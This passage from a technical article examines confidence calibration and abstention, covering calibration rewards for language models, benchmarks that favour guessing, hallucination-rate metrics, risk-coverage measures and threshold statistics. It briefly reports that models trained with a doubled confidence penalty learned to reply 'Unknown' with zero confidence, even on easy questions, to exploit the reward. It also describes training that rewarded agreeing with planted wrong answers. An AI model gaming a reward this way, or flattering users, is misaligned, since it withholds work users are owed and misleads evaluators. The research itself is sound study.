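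p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term vanishes only when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. For an answer with a 70% chance, the rewards are:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.45 |
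| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

If the model reports its confidence honestly, its expected reward is p², where p is the probability that its answer is right. This rises with p, so the model should also give the answer most likely to be right. Deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, which is never more than p².

Damani and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model. They trained it on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. To make some answers uncertain, they removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. They tested the model on similar questions and on six other datasets, ranging from trivia to school mathematics.

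| Training and confidence score | HotpotQA accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy on other sets | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning, stated confidence | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, probability of the answer's text | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
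| Right-or-wrong reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR, stated confidence | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

After ordinary training, the model's stated confidence was useless for finding errors. Its ECE equaled its error rate (37% on HotpotQA and 46% on the other datasets), as happens when a model gives near-100% confidence for every answer. RLCR lowered accuracy by about one point on HotpotQA and raised it by two on the other datasets, and it made the stated confidence informative on all of them.

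Ordinary training had little ranking ability to destroy, since the untrained model's AUROC was only 0.54, and neither model had been rewarded for stating its confidence well. The third row shows that the ordinary model still had information about its errors. On HotpotQA, the average probability it gave to the text of its answers ranked them slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence did. Damani and colleagues say that this score performs poorly, which is true of its calibration but not of its ranking. They attribute the high probabilities to the model usually settling on an answer during its reasoning, before it writes the answer down.

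As in the dispute over repairing image classifiers after training, the result depends on the task. When the model was trained on mathematics, the probability it assigned to its answer's text had an AUROC of only 0.52 on similar problems. RLCR reached 0.67, with accuracy of 72.7% against 72.9% for ordinary training. The separate classifier, a second large model trained to predict which answers were wrong, reached 0.78, but it fell to 0.55 on unfamiliar kinds of question, below RLCR's 0.60.

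Most of RLCR's gain in calibration came from the reward, not from asking the model to analyse its uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues asked the ordinary model to do this analysis before stating a confidence, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. RLCR without the analysis had an ECE of 0.09.

### When calibration costs accuracy

The weight of the confidence penalty matters a great deal. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares many rewards that depend on the stated confidence and whether the answer is right. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B, a smaller model, after training on three sets of questions. The second row is the RLCR reward.

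| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, easy | DeepMath, hard | HotpotQA with missing sources, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 32.3% | 53.1% | 41.9% | 21.0% |
| With Brier penalty | 31.2% | 51.1% | 39.8% | 20.3% |
| With Brier penalty doubled | 31.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 9.6% |
| Brier-log hybrid | 31.7% | 33.1% | 29.2% | 19.2% |

Doubling the penalty changes the expected reward for an honest answer from p² to p − 2p(1 − p), or p(2p − 1). This is negative whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.3, an honest answer earns −0.12 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. Some models learned to do this by replying "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

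If a system is allowed to abstain, giving up on questions it would probably get wrong is not obviously a fault. On HotpotQA, accuracy fell most in relative terms on the hard questions, as expected if the model was declining them. But on DeepMath the model also gave up on easy questions, which the reward does not favour.

The Brier-log hybrid gives a reward of q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, which penalises overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence. Tan and colleagues prove that a model still maximises this reward by answering as accurately as it can and stating its true confidence, yet accuracy on easy DeepMath questions fell by 20 points. One possible reason is that the hybrid reward rises little as a model improves on difficult questions, so the model learns slowly from it. Raising the chance of a right answer from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.10 to the expected right-or-wrong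 reward, 0.03 to the RLCR reward and only 0.016 to the hybrid.

The ordinary Brier penalty lowered accuracy by about two points on DeepMath and by about one or less on the other hard questions, so the trade-off is only partial. Models rewarded only for right answers were the most overconfident, and overconfidence generally fell as the penalty for it increased. These comparisons cover accuracy and average confidence, so they don't establish which reward produces confidence scores that best separate right answers from wrong ones.

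A reward can also target the ranking directly. Cui, Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, worked with models that answer questions about images. They sampled eight answers to each question and penalised the model whenever a right answer's confidence failed to exceed a wrong one's by at least 0.05:

penalty = max(0, 0.05 − (confidence of right answer − confidence of wrong answer))

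If the right answer has a confidence of 0.8 and the wrong one 0.9, the penalty is 0.15. Cui and colleagues report that this penalty raised accuracy substantially, so improving confidence doesn't have to reduce accuracy. But the penalty is based on comparing answers to the same question, while a system that abstains has to compare answers to different questions. They measured accuracy, ECE and the Brier score, none of which isolates how well confidence ranks answers across questions.

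A badly designed reward does not always do measurable harm to a model's confidence. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) rewarded Qwen3-8B for sounding certain and for agreeing with wrong answers planted in the prompt. Its ECE on 1,000 multiple-choice questions rose from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). Despite the paper's title, this gives no clear evidence of damage, perhaps because the model resisted the planted answers and the training was short.

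### Scores that reward guessing

People also shape models by choosing which versions to release and which methods to keep. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual scores favour guessing in these choices too. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know" when uncertain. A developer who keeps whatever raises the score will therefore tend to select models that guess.

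*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument, gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost all of them and gets more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains, but its accuracy is slightly lower, so o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy.

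They also tested a simple remedy on four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered every question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. This reduced wrong answers in all four models, but it also reduced right answers, so anyone judging by accuracy would have rejected it. The test shows that the incentive exists, but not how much of the guessing in today's models came from developers following it.

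Their proposed solution is to penalise errors and to state the penalty in the question. If a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and an error −L, then by Chow's rule a model should answer when its chance p of being right satisfies

p > L / (1 + L)

A penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50%, and a penalty of 3 sets it at 75%. Stating the penalty lets the same model guess in a quiz and abstain where errors do more harm. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini and o4-mini how answers would be scored, GPT-5-mini became the more accurate of the two.

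Some evaluators already score guessing separately from accuracy. In its overall index, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gives a 10% weight to accuracy on its factual test, AA-Omniscience, and a 5% weight to avoiding wrong guesses. If a model is right on half the questions and guesses wrongly on half of the rest, one more guess raises its expected score on the index only if the guess has at least a two-thirds chance of being right. This scoring therefore encourages guessing much less than accuracy alone would.

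The firm calls its measure of guessing the "hallucination rate". As *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning* explains, it is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't get right, including those it declined:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + declined)

Models varied widely in how often they guessed. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra guessed on 51% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. The rate was 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, the lowest of any model the firm had tested.

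These figures show differences between models but not what caused them. The companies trained their models in different ways, and no one has retrained one of the models with a different reward or selection rule and compared the results. Rates can also change quickly within one company. OpenAI's rate fell from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, without a loss of accuracy. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released about a year before Gemini 4 Argon, had a rate of 88%, possibly on an earlier version of the test.

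### Where the comparison with classifiers breaks down

A low hallucination rate doesn't prove that a model knows which of its answers are wrong. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model either gets wrong or declines. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 50 right. Its hallucination rate is 100%, because it declined none. If it instead declines 50 at random, it gets 25 right and 25 wrong, and the rate falls to 25/75, or 33%. Half its answers are still wrong, and its accuracy over all the questions has fallen from 50% to 25%. A lower rate with no loss of accuracy, as in GPT-6 Astra, is therefore better evidence of improvement.

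Guessing and poor ranking are different faults. An engineer sets an image classifier's threshold separately from its ranking, but a language model's "I don't know" combines the two. Its refusals give a single point on a risk-coverage curve and don't show how the error rate would change if it refused more often. A model that always guesses might still rank its answers very well by some other score, and a threshold on that score would then fix the guessing. Kalai's argument explains why a model might answer too often, but it doesn't imply that the model's ranking is bad.

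When a language model writes that it is 80% sure, that number is generated text, so it isn't the maximum softmax probability (MSP) either. Training may or may not have tied it to the chance that the answer is right. On HotpotQA, the probability of each answer's text was much better at ranking right answers above wrong ones than the ordinary model's stated confidence was.

The probability a language model assigns to its answer is only a rough counterpart of the MSP. A classifier spreads its probability over a fixed list of classes, but a language model splits the probability of one answer among its possible wordings, such as "Paris" and "the French capital". Results about the logits of a thousand-class image network, including the gradient argument about smoothing and the logit normalisation fix, therefore don't apply to the confidence a language model states in its own answers.

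## Choosing a training pipeline for a system that may abstain

The best training recipe depends on what the system does with the classifier's output.

| How the system uses the classifier | What should decide between recipes |
|---|---|
| It must answer every case, and people see only the answer | Top-1 accuracy |
| It can hand some cases to a person or a slower program | Coverage at the permitted error rate, or total cost if the costs are known |
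| People or programs also use the probabilities | Calibration as well |

An app that sorts holiday photographs must classify every picture, and nobody looks at its confidence. Its makers can keep label smoothing or mixup if it raises accuracy, even if the confidence scores become worse at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. A screening system that refers doubtful scans to a doctor depends on that ranking, so its makers should try repairing the confidence score before retraining the model. If the doctor reads the score as the probability that the answer is right, the score must also be calibrated.

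For tasks that need probabilities but don't allow abstention, Galil and colleagues suggest expected calibration error (ECE). ECE ignores ranking, so a team should pair it with a measure of ranking. Published results seldom help with systems that need both probabilities and abstention. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) observes that studies of calibration usually omit the risk-coverage curve, and studies of abstention usually omit calibration.

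### A cost example

Suppose an error costs 20 and a human review costs 1. Answering a case then costs, on average, 20 times its chance of error, so the system should hand any case with more than a 5% chance of error to a human. Two training recipes each produce a classifier, and we run both classifiers on the same 1,000 cases.

| | Recipe A | Recipe B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors at full coverage | 200 | 210 |
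| Cost of answering everything | 4,000 | 4,200 |
| Error rate at half coverage | 4% | 1.5% |
| Cost of errors among the 500 answers | 400 | 150 |
| Cost of 500 reviews | 500 | 500 |
| Total cost at half coverage | 900 | 650 |

Recipe B is less accurate, but it is the better choice for this system. Having people review everything would cost 1,000, so Recipe A saves 100 and Recipe B saves 350. If the only options are full and half coverage, Recipe B stays cheaper until a review costs 7.7, more than a third of the cost of an error. Above that, answering everything with Recipe A is cheapest.

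The example assumes that reviewers never make mistakes. If they got 2% of cases wrong, a review would cost 1.4 on average, and the system should hand over a case only when its own chance of error exceeds 7%. The cases it hands over are also likely to be harder than average for people.

Half coverage isn't necessarily the best choice for either recipe. If the next 100 cases in the ranking contain four errors, answering them costs 80 and saves 100 in reviews. With six errors, answering them costs 120, so the system should stop before them. The 5% therefore applies to the next cases in the ranking, not to all the answers together. A team that limited selective risk to 5% would answer too many cases, because the error rate among all answered cases is normally well below 5% when the rate among the next cases reaches it.

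Often nobody can quantify how bad an error or an abstention is. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of a self-driving car that hands control back to the driver, where the harm from either an error or a handover is hard to measure. A team can then set the highest error rate it will accept and look for the training pipeline with the most coverage at that rate.

The costs may also differ between cases, as when missing a tumour is worse than raising a false alarm. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, work out the rule for this situation. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs L and a needless refusal costs C, the system should answer when its chance p of being right satisfies

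p ≥ (L − C) / (1 + L)

With C = 2, the system needs a 50% chance of being right to answer a question with L = 5, and a 94% chance when L = 50. A ranking is no longer enough, because the system must compare each p with a different threshold. Calibration therefore matters even if nobody sees the probabilities.

Lei and colleagues tested 20 language models on questions where errors differed in severity, which they estimated by having language models judge which mistakes would be worst. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest accuracy on answerable questions, 75%. Gemini 3.6 Flash got 62% of them right but had the best usefulness score, 0.82 against 0.73. Half the questions had no proper answer, so the result reflects how readily the models declined to answer as well as how severe their errors were.

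### Comparing the metrics

| Measure | What improves it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | Right answers ranked above wrong ones | How many errors there are |
| AURC | Fewer errors, especially confident ones, and a better order | Whether accuracy or order has improved |
| Excess AURC | Mainly a better order | It still varies with accuracy |
| Normalised AURC | A better order, especially among confident answers | How many errors there are |
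| AUGRC | Fewer errors and a better order | Whether the most confident answers are safe |
| Coverage at a fixed error rate | More answers within the limit | The rest of the curve |
| ECE | Confidence closer to accuracy | The order |

Choosing a training recipe by AUROC is risky, because AUROC can rise when a recipe adds errors that are easy to detect. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, by Jaeger and colleagues, gives an example of how AUROC can mislead. It compares ConfidNet, which trains a second network to recognise errors, with Monte Carlo dropout, which averages many runs of a network with random parts switched off. ConfidNet had the better AUROC on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But training with dropout made the classifier more accurate, and Monte Carlo dropout had the better (lower) AURC, at 0.067 against 0.073 on CIFAR-100.

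Jaeger and colleagues therefore recommended AURC as the main measure. Less than two years later, three of those four researchers helped propose AUGRC as a replacement, because AURC gives so much weight to a few confident errors.

That weight can be an advantage for a strict system. In the ten-prediction example at the start, Model A made its two errors in first and last place. A model with its errors in fifth and sixth place would have the same accuracy, AUROC (0.5) and AUGRC (0.11). But it could answer its four most confident cases without a mistake, while Model A's most confident prediction is wrong. AURC reflects this difference, at 0.15 for the second model and 0.30 for Model A.

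When two curves cross, as they do for Recipes A and B, the better recipe depends on the coverage, so you can't choose between them by the area under each curve. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) criticizes AUROC on related grounds, because it includes parts of the ranking where no deployed system would set its threshold. If a team knows roughly how many cases it can hand over, it can average the selective risk over only the corresponding range of coverage, as Galil and colleagues suggest. Traub and colleagues mention a similar partial version of AUGRC.

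Two measures can rank scoring models differently even on the same set of answers. *SIEVES* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) compared two models that scored Gemini 3 Pro's answers to questions about very detailed images, 90% of which were right. One was trained only to predict whether an answer was correct, and the other was also trained to judge the parts of the image that Gemini offered as evidence. The simpler scorer had the better AURC, 0.035 against 0.044. But when at most 1% of accepted answers could be wrong, its coverage was only 4.5%, compared with 14.4% for the other.

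A team with a known error limit should therefore compare recipes by their coverage at that limit, but still plot the whole risk-coverage curve for each, because the limit may change and because one or two errors can greatly shift coverage at a 1% limit. Traub and colleagues accept comparisons at a fixed point on the curve for applications and intend AUGRC for research on methods. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of identifying molecules from their mass spectra, reports both a normalised AURC to judge the confidence score and the coverage at a range of error limits.

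### Making the comparison fair

Anyone starting from a pretrained model should check its training code or configuration file, as well as the paper, for label smoothing, mixup and CutMix. If neither file is available, the model's confidence scores may give a hint. With a thousand classes and α = 0.1, label smoothing sets the correct class's target probability to 0.9001, so a model whose top probability rarely goes much above 0.9 was probably trained with soft labels. However, other parts of training also lower confidence. The risk-coverage curve is the real test of how well the model can abstain.

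Rounding errors can make a training method look worse than it is at separating right answers from wrong ones. Softmax computed in 32-bit numbers rounds many high probabilities to exactly 1, so the answers that received them can no longer be ranked. Jaeger and colleagues found that this lowered the AUROC of a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 from 0.949 to 0.859. With 16-bit numbers, which they had tried to save disk space, it fell to 0.693. They recommend converting the logits to 64-bit numbers before the softmax. Without that step, a comparison could wrongly favour smoothing, because smoothed networks give fewer probabilities close enough to 1 to be rounded.

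Every candidate should then get the same repair options, including keeping the MSP. Cattelan and Silva argue for this because a model with a poor score is sometimes easy to improve. At a 2% error limit, for example, logit normalisation moved EfficientNet-V2-XL from behind ViT-B/32-SAM to well ahead of it. It still trailed ViT-L/16-384, which covers 61.9% of ImageNet images at that limit with the plain MSP.

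If the best repaired model still falls short, someone should look at its most confident errors before training again. Some may be mistakes in the test labels or pictures that people disagree on. These need repeated labels, as Rabanser and Papernot recommend, rather than a new training recipe.

If the errors are real, the simplest change to training is to leave out label smoothing, and then mixup and CutMix, while keeping everything else the same. Each version needs several runs with different random seeds, because a difference as small as 200 versus 210 errors in 1,000 cases could easily be chance. More elaborate remedies, such as ranking losses and ensembles, can wait until this comparison shows how much the soft labels matter.

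### Setting the threshold

A threshold that keeps errors below 1% on one set of cases may let through more on the next. Geifman and El-Yaniv deal with this by working out how high the true error rate could plausibly be. If k of n accepted cases are wrong, the upper bound b is the solution of

Σⱼ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ, for j from 0 to k

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of n, and δ is the accepted chance that the true rate is above b. The left-hand side is the probability of seeing at most k errors if the true rate were b.

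With no errors, only one term remains, and the equation becomes (1 − b)ⁿ = δ. For a 1% limit at 95% confidence, n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99, or just over 298. A team therefore needs about 300 accepted cases with no errors to support the claim that at most 1% of answers are wrong, and each error raises the number of cases needed.

| Errors found | Accepted cases needed for a 1% limit at 95% confidence |
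|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

These are accepted cases only. At 50% coverage, finding 299 of them takes about 600 labelled cases, and at 10% coverage about 3,000.

Even then, a good system will often fail the test. A system with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has a 78% chance of making at least one error in 299 answers. To avoid rejecting good systems by bad luck, a team needs a test that uses a much larger sample and allows some errors.

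The calculation also assumes that the team fixed the threshold beforehand. If the team tries many thresholds on the same cases and keeps the best one, that threshold is more likely to have met the limit by chance. Geifman and El-Yaniv's program searches for the threshold by repeatedly halving the range, accepting more cases when the bound is below the limit and fewer when it isn't. To allow for the search, it divides δ by the number of steps. With 5,000 labelled cases there are 13 steps, and the number of error-free answers needed for a 1% limit rises from 299 to 554.

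A simpler approach is to choose the threshold on one set of labelled cases and test that single threshold on another. The test cases must also not have been used to choose the recipe or tune the score, because the best of several candidates tends to look better on the data used to pick it than on new data.

Geifman and El-Yaniv split the CIFAR-10 test images into two halves of 5,000 in this way. With a 1% limit on the error rate among accepted answers, their threshold accepted 78.2% of the first half, and 0.79% of those answers were wrong. On the second half it accepted 78.6%, and 0.92% were wrong, still under the limit.

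However, the reported bound for this threshold, 0.99% with 99.9% confidence, looks too low. The first half had 31 errors in 3,911 answers, for which the paper's formula gives a bound of about 1.5%. The method is sound, but anyone who uses it should recompute the bound and not rely on those figures to choose a sample size.

Later methods offer alternatives. *Learn then Test* (2021) uses the same binomial calculation to test each candidate threshold statistically, and applies this to ImageNet. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) studies choosing the lowest threshold that meets the limit on the labelled cases. Its guarantee is about the chance that the next accepted answer is wrong, averaged over all the labelled sets the team might have drawn. A hospital with only one labelled set may prefer Geifman and El-Yaniv's kind of bound, which holds with high probability for the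 set it has.

### Testing on the cases the system will meet

All these guarantees assume that future cases resemble the labelled ones. Jaeger and colleagues show how badly a choice can go wrong when this assumption fails. They trained a vision transformer to detect cancer in tissue images from some hospitals, then tested two confidence scores on images from the same hospitals and from a different one. The table gives each score's AURC, where lower is better.

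| Confidence score | Same hospitals | Different hospital |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.00009 | 0.063 |
| MSP averaged over dropout runs | 0.00005 | 0.304 |

The dropout version is slightly better on familiar images but worse at the new hospital, where its selective risk, averaged over all coverages, is 30%. Results on this dataset can vary a lot between training runs, so the reversal matters more than the exact figures. Across all the datasets tested, no newer confidence score beat the softmax scores over a realistic range of changes in the images.

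A team that expects new cameras, new hospitals or bad weather should collect labelled cases from those conditions, redraw the risk-coverage curve and recheck the threshold. Training with soft labels is another reason to run these tests, because the networks that Xia and colleagues trained with label smoothing accepted many sketches they had misclassified.

The checks have to continue once the system is in use. Reviewers see only the cases where the system abstains, so its confident errors can go unnoticed. Someone should regularly check a random sample of the cases it answers itself.

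### When smoothing is still reasonable

Label smoothing is a sensible choice if it raises accuracy and the system must answer all or nearly all cases. Xia and colleagues cite earlier work in which it raised accuracy when many training labels were wrong. Calibration alone is a weaker reason to use it, since temperature scaling can correct overconfidence without retraining.

Label smoothing can also be reasonable for a system that abstains often, provided the team can repair the confidence score. Xia and colleagues note that smoothing followed by logit normalisation is much simpler than most training methods designed for abstention. The table compares this kind of repair with other options. Each option also needs labelled cases to set and test the threshold.

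| Option | Effect on accuracy | Extra computation | Extra labelled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| New score from the logits | None | Almost none | Fewer than 500 cases on ImageNet |
| Second network that predicts errors from features | None | Training and running a small network | 10,000 cases in a CIFAR-100 experiment |
| Retraining without smoothing | Often a small loss | A full training run | None |
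| Ensemble of five networks | Usually a gain | Five times the training and five times the work per case | None |

Dropping label smoothing can lower accuracy enough to matter. In the MaxSup experiments, the small vision transformer lost 1.7 points without it. Retraining also takes a lot of hardware. Xia and colleagues trained their ResNet-50 for 120 epochs and their vision transformer for 300, each on four A100 GPUs. An ensemble requires extra computation for as long as the system is in use, which is partly why Cattelan and Silva left ensembles out of their study.

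If a classifier has only two classes, such as "tumour" and "no tumour", neither logit normalisation nor temperature scaling can improve its ranking. There is little evidence that smoothing harms such classifiers, but any harm would be hard to repair, so a team should train the classifier both with and without smoothing and compare the two curves before choosing one.
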